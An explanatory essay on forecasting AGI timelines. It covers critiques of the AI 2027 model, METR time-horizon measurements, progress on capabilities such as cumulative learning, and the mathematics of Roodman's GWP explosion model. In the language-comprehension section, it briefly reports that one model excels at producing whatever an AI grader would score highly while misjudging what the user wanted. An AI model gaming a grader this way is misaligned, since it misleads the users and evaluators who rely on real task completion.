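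The simulation then allows for AI systems speeding up AI research. Lifland's median estimate was that superhuman coders would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, with smaller speed-ups before then. A month of progress at the 2024 pace therefore takes less and less calendar time. In April 2025 the method gave a median of December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. Lifland's 80% range ran from December 2025 to beyond 2050.

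Lifland's estimate for the feedback gap shows how much judgment went into these figures. He guessed that removing RE-Bench's automatic scoring would set AI systems back by 1 to 18 months of progress. He thought this was only 5% to 50% of the way to tasks whose results are very hard to evaluate, so he multiplied by between 2 and 10. He then assumed that a system able to do very large coding projects would already have covered 50% to 90% of the distance, so he scaled the result down. He had an OpenAI model combine the ranges, got roughly 0.8 to 45 months, and kept that because it seemed about right.

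Jurkovic looked at METR's test results instead. AI systems' success on messy tasks had lagged behind their success on tidier ones by about 15 months for tasks under an hour and 7 months for longer tasks. He expected systems to have closed part of this gap by then, so his median estimate was 3 months.

### The dispute over the gaps

In June 2025 titotal (2025), a physicist who writes under a pseudonym, noted in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* that the simulation did not use the curve Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted to the RE-Bench scores. Instead, each forecaster had entered a range of dates for matching the best human score. Jurkovic's most likely date was in the second half of 2025, while the fitted curve pointed to 2026.

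The curve rises towards a ceiling, which Lifland and Jurkovic guessed was about 2.0. They reported that moving the ceiling between 1.75 and 2.25 made little difference, but titotal noted that every value in that range is above the target of 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI systems would never reach the target. When titotal had a computer choose the ceiling as well, the resulting curve showed AI systems already close to their maximum.

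titotal's main complaint about the gaps was that they are guesses about a technology that doesn't yet exist, and nobody can check them against data. The critique also drew six curves through METR's time-horizon results, each with a plausible story about which results to ignore. They gave dates for the superhuman coder ranging from 2026 to 2035, and one curve never got there. titotal endorsed none of the six.

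Lifland and his *AI 2027* co-author Kokotajlo thanked titotal, paid a $500 reward for the errors found, and agreed that they should have explained the RE-Bench adjustment better. They thought it might be best to drop RE-Bench, which they had built into the method before METR published its time-horizon results. But they defended the use of judgment. They thought a curve with a ceiling of about 0.5 made no sense, because METR's reference solutions scored 1.0. They also said there was no feasible way to test every important factor against data, and that leaving those factors out would make the forecast worse.

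*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the disagreement to differing views on how closely a forecasting model should match past data. titotal wanted a close match throughout, which the essay argues was too demanding in several places. titotal seems right that the month figures are opinions and that the graphs made them look more like measurements. But a forecaster who leaves out the feedback gap because nobody can measure it is in effect guessing that closing it will take no time. The method is better used to show which opinions the date depends on. For instance, titotal found that removing the research speed-ups delayed Lifland's original median by four years.

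Later revisions also came largely from changes to the model. In May 2025 Lifland moved his median from December 2028 to March 2030, mostly because he changed how the model handled diminishing returns to research and the growth of the research workforce. In December he and his colleagues reported a bug that had exaggerated the speed-ups and shifted the median by about nine months. They also published a replacement model. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), improvements to the modelling had shifted the group's median for fully automated coding by roughly three to five years, more than new evidence about AI systems had. A change in a forecast like this therefore doesn't necessarily mean that anything has happened in AI.

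### Counting the insights still needed

In the late 2010s, a research organisation called the Median Group tried to forecast AI timelines without naming the missing capabilities. It listed major technical insights from the history of AI and built an interactive model that estimates how long the remaining insights will take. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* quotes the core assumption that AI progresses through fundamental advances in understanding, which improve what systems can do without using more resources. The group counted these advances separately from growth in computing power, which it regarded as expensive, finite and not enough by itself.

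The user of the model states how much of the necessary insight researchers already have. This estimate can be a probability distribution, such as a Pareto distribution, whose long tail allows for the possibility that most of the work is still to come. The model supplies the rate of discovery. According to a review of timeline models by the research institute Epoch AI, the Median Group estimated this rate by fitting a straight line to the discoveries since 1945 that it judged at least as significant as the LSTM, a 1990s neural network design that helped computers process long sequences such as sentences.

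A simplified version shows why the starting guess matters so much. If researchers have found a fraction f of the insights in T years at a constant rate, the rest will take

T × (1 − f) / f years

From 1945 to 2020 is 75 years. Someone who thought in 2020 that researchers had 80% of the insights would expect to wait about 19 more years. At 50% the wait is another 75 years, and at 10% it is 675. Nobody knows this fraction, f, and allowing for small values spreads the forecast over centuries. Epoch AI put the model's chance of AGI at 4% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median date after 3000. It estimated some of these figures by fitting a curve to the others.

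Epoch AI's staff didn't find the model very convincing. They gave it 3% of their total weight across five models, compared with 50% for Cotra's, which is based on the computing power that AGI might require. One weakness is that deciding which discoveries count takes judgment. A bigger one is probably that the model doesn't account for computing power. If a larger version of an existing system gains a missing ability, the list gets shorter without any new insight, and the model can't include that progress.

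### Forgotten items and hard last steps

Lifland and Jurkovic added a gap to cover anything missing from their list. This is better than ignoring possible omissions, but the gap's length is hard to estimate. Jurkovic's median estimate was 3 months and FutureSearch's was nearly 15.

Their list has no separate entry for lasting learning, the ability most often listed as missing. FutureSearch raised it while discussing feedback, noting that a system would need memory to track dozens of people's changing and often unstated preferences. Someone who thinks lasting learning is a separate and difficult problem would add years to the forecast.

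A related objection is that researchers solve the easy problems first. If so, the pace of past milestones makes the remaining ones look easier than they are. In the example of three sequential gaps, suppose the last takes thirty years on average instead of ten. The median rises from 27 years to about 42. If researchers work on the gaps in parallel, the median still rises from 16 years to about 26, because AGI arrives only when the slowest gap is closed. The participant in the 2020 thread whose median was 2079 similarly worried that a few essential tasks would be very hard to automate and would hold up everything else.

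The usual reply is that research effort has grown too. Epoch AI notes that the straight line in the insights model may be too optimistic if researchers have already made the easiest discoveries, but too pessimistic if greater investment speeds up discovery. Lifland and Jurkovic go further and expect AI systems to do a growing share of the research. Their reply depends on AI being good at the work needed to close the last gaps, and it is much weaker if that work requires a new idea that AI systems are poor at finding.

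The forecast also depends on how likely the forecaster thinks it is that a gap will be very hard to close. Lifland's range for the feedback gap implies only about a 1% chance that closing it would take twenty years or more at the 2024 pace. He himself noted that progress on tasks with easily checked results had repeatedly surprised him but had less practical effect than he expected. A forecaster who suspected that current training methods can't handle vague tasks at all would put the chance of such a long wait far above 1%, and this change alone would make late dates much more likely.

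### Rates of progress and direct dates

Grace (2015), in *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, reported that AI researchers gave much more pessimistic answers when asked about rates of progress than when asked when AI would reach human level. For example, a researcher might say that the field had covered a tenth of the distance in the last twenty years, which implies another 180 years at the same speed, yet give a date only a few decades away. Grace described the finding as very preliminary, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it is a reason for caution about dates calculated by dividing the remaining distance by the past speed.

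The direct dates could be wishful, like the guesses of Kahneman's textbook committee. Grace suggested that researchers may instead expect abnormally fast progress before human-level AI arrives, and said there could be many other explanations. Progress is sometimes abrupt. An amount of explosive that could blow up one tree stump in the year 800 could blow up a little over three in the 1930s. About a decade later, with nuclear weapons, the same amount could blow up around nine thousand, which Grace put at about 6,000 years of progress in a single step. Nobody could have predicted that jump by extending the earlier rate. But Grace called such jumps historical exceptions, so a forecaster needs a specific reason to expect one in AI.

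The two answers can be consistent without a sudden jump if progress is speeding up. RTInsights' *When Machines Overtake Us* describes a survey of AI experts in which 67% said progress had been faster in the second half of their careers. Suppose the field covered a tenth of the distance in the last twenty years and its speed doubles in each twenty-year period from now on. It would cover two tenths in the next twenty years and four tenths in the twenty after that, and finish in about 48 years instead of the 180 it would take at a constant speed.

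## Which of the capabilities listed in 2020 do AI systems have by late 2026?

In August 2020, SDM forecast that AI systems would understand language by 2025 and gain the other capabilities on Russell's list over roughly the three decades to 2050. SDM gave no test for any of them, so the verdicts in this table depend partly on which evidence the reader accepts.

| Item | SDM's expectation in 2020 | Late 2026 |
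|---|---|---|
| Language comprehension | By 2025 | Achieved by most measures |
| Cumulative learning | Perhaps through better reinforcement learning | Partly achieved through written records, but models don't keep what they learn on a job |
| Discovering new actions | "No idea" how | Achieved in simple games, weak in open research |
| Managing mental activity | "No idea" how | Partly achieved by reasoning models |

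### Language comprehension

The date for language comprehension has held up well. GPT-5, which received full marks for reading and writing, came out in August 2025.

People now complain more about models misjudging intentions than about models misreading sentences. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. Zvi also found the model very good at producing whatever an AI grader would score highly, so it may understand a request and still do something else.

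A model can also read a firm's documents without a mistake and have retained nothing from them by the next day, but that is better counted as a failure of memory.

### Long-range planning

Long-range planning has no separate item in Russell's list, but it depends on the last two items in the table. The best available measure of it is METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced to express AI ability in human terms.

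METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and times how long people with relevant expertise take to do them. Each model then attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is 50%. A 12-hour horizon means that the model should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours, not that the model works for 12 hours.

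Task length is a reasonable stand-in for planning because AI agents seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out any single one (METR, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 2025).

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 25 minutes |
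| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | about 1 hour |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | at least 16 hours | 4 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | – |

The 50% figures up to Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR has changed its tasks and calculations over time, so the rows are not exactly comparable.

The gap between the two columns is large because success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer. On METR's older set of tasks, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gave GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Raising the odds of success from 1:1 to 4:1 therefore meant making the task about 5.5 times shorter. On the same curve, 90% success (odds of 9:1) corresponds to a task of only about nine minutes. Even 80% is low for a job with many parts, because an agent that has to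 get ten such tasks right in a row, with no chance to correct a mistake, would succeed about 11% of the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks METR was using. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs hard tasks that the model fails as well as easy ones that it passes. Opus 4.6 passed some of the hardest tasks, which left little data to constrain the upper end of its estimate. The estimate was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The choice of statistical method also matters more when there are few failures. METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones.

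On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. The working-week figure for Astra comes from press coverage of this update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which also gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow tenfold every year. The new tasks address METR's shortage of hard tasks, but their difficulty is somewhat uncertain because most of the human times are estimates, since few people will spend weeks on a test.

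Two reanalyses from late 2026 suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for the uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking a person 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI systems as tasks taking 30. The rise from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 was therefore probably less impressive than it looks, but this doesn't affect the later rise from hours to days.

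The figures are lower for real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks at the company on their own. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The 50% horizon on this work was therefore probably two or three hours in October, far short of a week. Success depended heavily on the kind of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

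In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor Naam estimated that the 80% horizon on real work was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for vague or impossible tasks and broken tools. Extrapolations from METR's data give horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin attributes such differences to the tasks. A computer can score all of them, none involves working with or against other agents, and few penalize mistakes or limit the resources a model can use. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. That seems too strong, because success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, though some of the rise could reflect researchers learning what to delegate.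 AI systems have made rapid progress at long tasks since 2020, but METR's horizons overstate the length of the jobs that people can safely leave to them.

### Discovering new actions

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer than most tests to what Russell meant by discovering actions. It places a model in small game worlds without instructions, and the model has to find out what its moves do and what counts as winning. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the test organisers' software and 99.9% with OpenAI's, which gave it a better memory. Astra could apparently discover how most of the games work, and it probably failed more often because it lost track of what it had discovered than because it hadn't discovered enough.

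The games are still much simpler than the problem facing Russell's robot, which has to discover the action of standing up. In a game, there are only a handful of moves, and the effect of each is visible immediately.

Open research problems are a harder test because useful steps may take days to find and most attempts fail. METR tested six AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. Each AI model started from the March 2026 record and had up to $10,000 to spend per run, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvement beyond random variation. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%.

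People need roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500, for each 1% improvement. METR calculated that a person and an AI system would achieve the same improvement for the same money at a budget between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model. Above that budget, the person would achieve more. The contest's maintainer judged that about 70% of the AI systems' ideas were usable in principle but that many weren't very original, though he praised one clever low-level change from GPT-5.5. METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and newer models might do better.

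AI systems have done far more in mathematics, if the latest reports hold up. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This makes a hidden error much less likely, but we can't tell from it how much of the discovery was Claude's. Either way, such a result would be hard to reconcile with the idea that AI systems can only rearrange steps people have already found.

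Feedback may explain the difference between the two fields. A model searching for a proof can check within seconds whether a step is valid, whereas testing an idea for training a network faster takes an expensive experiment, and the result may be noise.

### Managing mental activity

GPT-3 began its answer immediately and did about the same amount of computation for each word. A reasoning model first writes out a long series of reasoning steps, often called a chain of thought. OpenAI released o1, its first model of this kind, in December 2024. Developers train these models largely through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The training strengthens the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers, and the models learn to break problems into parts, check results and abandon approaches that aren't working.

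Reasoning models work much more like Lee Sedol playing Go than like AlphaGo, because they can choose among many kinds of computation and spend longer on harder problems.

GPT-6 Astra can do much longer tasks when it reasons in writing. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's 50% horizon without a chain of thought at probably 15 to 40 minutes. With written reasoning, it manages about a week on METR's tasks. The two sets of tasks differ, so the ratio between these figures would mean little, but the gap is very large. The researchers had underestimated the horizon without written reasoning. Their median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028, and they expected about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

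Russell wanted a system that judges which thoughts are worth having, which is more demanding than working through a problem at length. People still do part of this for the models by choosing how much effort a model should put in. Zvi notes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads one index of model ability at its maximum effort setting but ties with its rivals one level down. A system with the control Russell described would determine for itself when the extra effort was worthwhile.

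People also make most of the larger decisions about what to think about. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), describes what OpenAI's researchers told the company about its Astra models. Those who work on safety and on the later stages of training said all the main ideas came from people. Some who work on the first stage had developed solutions with an AI agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. The researchers thought they were still better than AI at choosing promising directions, though one doubted that this would last long. Reasoning models have a large part of the capability Russell listed when they work on a single problem, but much less of it when they work on a research programme.

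### Cumulative learning

AI systems can now build on earlier learning in three ways. An agent can write down what it learned and reread it later, a developer can train a new version of the model on it, or the model's internal settings can change as it works.

Most current systems rely on notes and long context windows, which leave the model unchanged. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much these methods can achieve within a single test. Notes can also last for months if the agent keeps its files. But the model has to reread them each time, and they contain only what seemed worth recording, which was Patel's complaint about session summaries.

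METR's time horizons are weak evidence of whether notes are enough for a real job. Lee points out that METR's tasks are well defined and self-contained, while tasks at work are often connected. A model doesn't need anything it learned on earlier METR tasks to do the next one.

The people METR times also start fresh. Naam notes that their times reflect a generally skilled programmer, and that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If so, a task that takes METR's testers a 40-hour week might take an expert as little as four hours. That is close to the length of task on which OpenAI's agents succeed about half the time, assuming that OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers. Much of the gap between the benchmark and real work could then come from knowledge that only experienced staff have, some of it learned on the job. At 80% success, Naam's ratios are 33 and 41, so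 a factor of ten cannot explain the whole difference. The rest may come from things like unclear instructions.

Retraining a model on new experience does change its settings, and developers do it often. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Retraining through reinforcement learning has produced large gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as when choosing a research direction. Much of what an employee learns is of that kind. For example, an employee writes better emails after six months even though nobody marks each one right or wrong.

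A general release also gives every user the same new knowledge, whereas an employee learns how one particular firm works. And training a neural network on new material can damage what it already knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. People who learn a new skill at work don't usually get worse at following instructions. Users' complaints about GPT-6.2 may be a mild case of catastrophic forgetting. Zvi had thought that models no longer had trouble understanding what the user wants, but the problem came back in a model that was otherwise more capable. He doesn't establish the cause, and OpenAI may have put its effort elsewhere.

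Patel meant learning that changes the model as it works. The leading models still seem to lack this ability, as Forrester's complaint about Astra suggests. The evidence is limited for such an important item, because most benchmarks, including METR's, start every task afresh.

A convincing test would be to give one system a series of related jobs over several months and compare it with a fresh copy that had the same notes. If the experienced system did better on the later jobs and no worse on its old ones, it would have learned something that notes could not supply. If the test instead showed that notes are enough, this gap would matter much less than Patel thinks.

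Russell's own version of the item is closer to being met. The physicists who detected gravitational waves didn't have to rediscover general relativity, because they could read about it. Science accumulates mostly in writing, so an AI system with a poor memory could still take part if it can read earlier work and add to it. The agents in the NanoGPT contest did this on a small scale. They started from a record that volunteers had built up over dozens of steps, though they added very little to it.

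The reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a larger example. Zvi writes that Anthropic has used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. Some of the cut may have come from just removing repetition, but some may have come from better intermediate results, which shorten a proof much as a new concept shortened the rules in Russell's backgammon example. Mathematicians and other models can build on a checked proof, even if the model that wrote it has no memory of it.

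### Order and pace

SDM thought reinforcement learning might supply cumulative learning. Instead, it made reasoning models work, so AI systems progressed first on managing mental activity. They are now furthest behind on cumulative learning, which SDM listed directly after language.

Progress has been faster than SDM assumed. SDM allowed three decades for three items, or one every ten years, but AI systems achieved substantial parts of two within about two years of the date SDM gave for language. This pace fits SDM's inside-view date of about 2035 better than it fits the three-decade assumption.

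AI systems may now be speeding up AI development. Several prominent forecasters became much more alarmed after METR concluded in November 2026 that AI development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. If the whole field sped up as much, the 24 years left on SDM's schedule would become 12, ending in 2038. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and the speedup was measured by scores on well-specified tests.

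A faster average pace also doesn't help much in predicting when AI systems will be able to store memories, the capability that is furthest behind. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on it, so there is no trend to extrapolate. One good idea could close the gap next year, or the gap could delay AGI for decades while everything else improves.

The tests have also changed since 2020. Sarma and colleagues note that AI systems often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years of release, and testers then write harder ones. METR's newest tasks require judgment, which nobody in 2020 listed as a separate capability. In one task, models design tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the results good enough to use. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

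In the case of judgment, this change seems fair, though a critic could call it changing the rules after losing. METR's earlier tasks left judgment out only to make scoring easy, and the agents' lower success on real work suggests that the omission mattered. Judgment is the kind of gap that Russell said people might discover only by building the system. This gap may not last. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the test-design task, on which every model was "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR has too few tasks of this kind to say how fast models are improving at them.

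## How does a model of economic history arrive at 2047?

Roodman first estimated how strongly the growth rate has risen with the size of the world economy since 10,000 BCE, then used that estimate to project superexponential growth into the future. The forecast uses no figures from after 2019, because Roodman finished the paper in June 2020 and kept the same median date when releasing it as a preprint in May 2026.

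### Twelve thousand years of output

In Roodman's data, GWP grows by a factor of about 46,000, from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019. Amounts are in 1990 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries. The growth rates in the last column are calculated from his figures.

| Year | Population (millions) | Output per person | GWP (billions) | Yearly growth since previous row |
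|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | $400 | $1.6 | – |
| 5000 BCE | 5 | $404 | $2.0 | 0.005% |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | $444 | $22 | 0.06% |
| 1 CE | 168 | $467 | $78 | 0.13% |
| 1000 | 265 | $453 | $120 | 0.04% |
| 1500 | 438 | $625 | $274 | 0.17% |
| 1820 | 1,042 | $712 | $741 | 0.3% |
| 1913 | 1,793 | $1,543 | $2,767 | 1.4% |
| 1950 | 2,528 | $2,104 | $5,318 | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6,077 | $6,057 | $36,806 | 3.9% |
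| 2019 | 7,620 | $9,663 | $73,640 | 3.7% |

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a non-technical essay about the work, explains that the first GWP figure, for 10,000 BCE, is an estimated 4 million people multiplied by $400 a year, which the economic historian Angus Maddison took as the income needed for bare subsistence. Most people lived only a little above subsistence until about 1800, so early GWP growth is mostly population growth. The population figures before 1500 come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who jokingly admitted that they occasionally guessed. Scholars build such estimates from evidence like ancient censuses and the number of people that a given kind of farming could feed.

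Maddison estimated income per person for the years 1 and 1000, and for various years from 1500 onwards. To fill in the years between, Roodman assumed that income per person moved in step with population. This assumption can be wrong. For example, historians think European incomes rose after the Black Death, but in Roodman's series world income per person falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, from $551 to $541, because population fell. Roodman gave the oldest figures a third as much weight as the newest, based on a published guide to their reliability that allows an error of 100% for 10,000 BCE and 1% for 2000.

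He had figures going back a million years but preferred to start in 10,000 BCE. The older figures are even more conjectural, and before language developed, perhaps 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, inventions may have spread no faster than their inventors' descendants. After 1950 he used only one figure per decade, plus the one for 2019, which left 36 figures covering 12,000 years.

### From faster growth to infinite output

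Without randomness, the core of the model is a single equation:

g = aY^B

Y is GWP, g is its growth rate, and a is a constant. B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. If B were zero, the economy would grow exponentially, at a constant rate. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55, so the growth rate doubles each time the economy becomes about 3.5 times as large.

The time to infinity follows in a few steps. When Y grows by 1%, Y^B grows by about B%. Y grows at the rate g, so the growth rate itself must grow at the rate Bg:

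dg/dt = Bg²

This means that 1/g falls by exactly B every year, however large the economy is. Getting from a growth rate of g₀ to a higher rate g₁ therefore takes

(1/g₀ − 1/g₁) / B years

As g₁ rises without limit, 1/g₁ shrinks to zero, so growth and output become infinite after

1 / (B × g₀) years

For an economy of 2019's size, the fitted equation gives growth of about 7% a year, far above the 2.9% recorded that year. Starting from 7%, the modeled economy would become infinite in 1/(0.55 × 0.07) ≈ 26 years, around 2045, close to the published median of 2047.

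| Years from the start | Growth rate | GWP (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | $74 |
| 13 | 14% | $260 |
| 19.5 | 28% | $920 |
| 22.7 | 56% | $3,200 |
| 26 | infinite | infinite |

Growth passes 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth, about six years before the end.

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same equation to 2,000 years of world population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Roodman fitted the equation to GWP rather than population, partly because he thinks output better indicates how much a society can innovate.

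### Adding luck

A single smooth curve leaves no room for plagues, wars and lucky inventions, so Roodman added random shocks:

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ√(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

Here dY is the change in GWP over a very short time dt. The part multiplied by dt is predictable. Dividing it by Y gives a growth rate of sY^B + δ, which is the simple equation with a replaced by s and a small correction δ added. The part multiplied by dW is random. Each dW is a tiny step, as likely to go up as down, and the sum of the steps over one year has a variance of one.

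| Parameter | Meaning | Estimate (GWP in billions) |
|---|---|---|
| s | How much growth comes from reinvesting output | 0.000147 |
| B | How strongly growth depends on size | 0.552 |
| δ | Gain or loss at a fixed yearly rate | −0.0000337 |
| σ | Size of the random shocks | 0.00457 |

The estimate of δ means that the economy's productive capacity decays by only about 0.003% a year. Roodman thinks such a low rate is implausible for buildings or skills but could make sense if ideas are what matters in the long run.

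The estimate of σ looks too high for the modern economy. At the 2019 level of output, it implies that annual growth typically differs from its expected rate by about 10 percentage points, but actual world growth since 1950 has stayed between about −1% and 7%. Roodman chose this form for the random term because it makes the equation solvable, and he warns that it may misstate how random economic history has been.

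The solution resembles the derivation above. If we ignore the tiny decay rate, Y^(−B) is proportional to 1/g. In the random version, it moves irregularly towards zero instead of falling by the same amount every year, and output becomes infinite when it reaches zero. Financial economists use this kind of path to model interest rates, and mathematicians had already worked out its probabilities, so Roodman could use a formula to calculate the chance of an explosion by any given year.

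To fit the model, he searched for the parameter values that make the recorded figures most probable, calculating the probability of each figure given the one before it. This method works well when the gaps between figures are uneven, and here the first two figures are 5,000 years apart and the last two only nine. When he tested it on simulated histories whose true B he knew, its estimates were typically off by about 0.05, compared with 0.14 for the method an earlier economist had used on population.

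Random shocks have lasting effects in this model because a smaller economy also grows more slowly. Roodman simulated twenty histories that all start with an economy of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE. One reaches infinity by 3000 BCE, while others have not done so by 5000 CE. He imagines that somebody in the early one invented the wheel a thousand years sooner. From that starting point, the model's median date for reaching infinity is 1527.

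The shocks also delay the explosion slightly. With the estimates in the table, the modeled economy becomes infinite about 25 years after 2019 without shocks, while the median with shocks is about 28 years. Random swings slow typical growth because an economy that grows by 10% and then shrinks by 10% ends up 1% smaller.

### The date and its margin of error

Roodman reports a 95% confidence range of 16 years either side of 2047, or 2031 to 2063. This is the margin of error for the median date, not the range of likely dates for the explosion, and it arises because he estimated four parameters from 36 rough figures. The explosion's date also depends on chance, so even if every parameter were exactly right, his formula would give a 90% probability that it falls between about 2040 and 2059. A complete forecast has to include both kinds of uncertainty, which makes it wider than either range suggests.

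The date also depends on which figures go into the fit. Roodman tried four versions and "mildly" preferred the last one in this table.

| Figures used | B | Median explosion |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| From 1 million BCE, one per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 10,000 BCE, one per decade after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |

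The medians span 32 years. Roodman dropped most of the yearly figures because booms and slumps tend to cancel out and can make the long-run acceleration look weaker than it is. This is a sensible judgment call, but it brings the date forward by 26 years. The million-year versions have a different problem. When fitted to all the figures from 1 million BCE onward, the model gives a 98% chance that an economy starting at the first of them would have dwindled away without ever taking off.

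The forecast is not very sensitive to errors in the ancient figures. When Roodman cut the figure for 10,000 BCE by almost two thirds, with smaller cuts for later years, the median moved only to 2050. When he raised the figures by the corresponding factors, it moved to 2043. The shifts are probably small because a twofold or threefold error is small compared with 46,000-fold growth. Switching to another economist's estimates of early income had a larger effect, moving the median from 2031 to 2022 when both series ended in 2000.

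The choice of what to measure matters much more. When Roodman fitted the same equation to world population, the median was 2175, presumably because birth rates have fallen so much. With GWP per person, it was 2028, although the equation fitted that series less well. He argues that GWP suits the model best because societies reinvest total output, not output per person.

### Odds of 1 in 10^69

According to the fitted model, the chance that the world economy never explodes to infinity is about 1 in 10^69. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make such an explosion merely possible, rather than nearly certain.

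This probability is less impressive given that the model's only alternative to an explosion is for output to eventually dwindle to nothing. With the fitted parameters, steady growth of 2% or 3% for ever is impossible. For output to dwindle away, shocks would have to shrink the economy until decay outweighed growth. Roodman's central estimate puts that point at output of $69 million a year, enough to support about 170,000 people at $400 each. The odds of 1 in 10^69 are therefore roughly the odds that bad luck shrinks the world economy by a factor of a million before it can explode.

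They also assume that the model's structure is right. Roodman notes that his simulations allow only for randomness and for errors in the parameters. Even slight doubt about the structure makes the chance of no explosion much larger. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that growth follows a different law, under which it never explodes, should put the chance of no explosion at about 10%.

The four versions in the table above give odds ranging from about 1 in 10^43 to 1 in 10^153, which is another reason not to take the figure literally. Roodman also ran a test that strongly favoured accelerating growth over a single long-run growth rate for the whole 12,000 years, but hardly anyone believes in a single rate. The test doesn't rule out growth that accelerated for a long time and then stopped accelerating.

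### Why a larger economy might grow faster

The curve is explained by a feedback loop in which more output supports more people and more research, which produce more ideas, which raise output again. Roodman explains that for most of history the loop ran mainly through population. A better way to grow wheat fed more people, and some of them made discoveries of their own. In the last century or so, women in most of the world have had fewer children as living standards rose, but richer societies also spend more on research, so more output can still lead to more ideas.

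The acceleration is possible because everyone can use the same idea at once, whereas only one farmer can plough a given field. Every farmer can use a better method of ploughing, so a single discovery can make the whole world economy more productive.

Roodman illustrates the loop with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output per year. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills is like building a second copy of the economy, so output doubles. Doubling technology means getting twice as much from the same inputs, so output doubles again, to four units per year.

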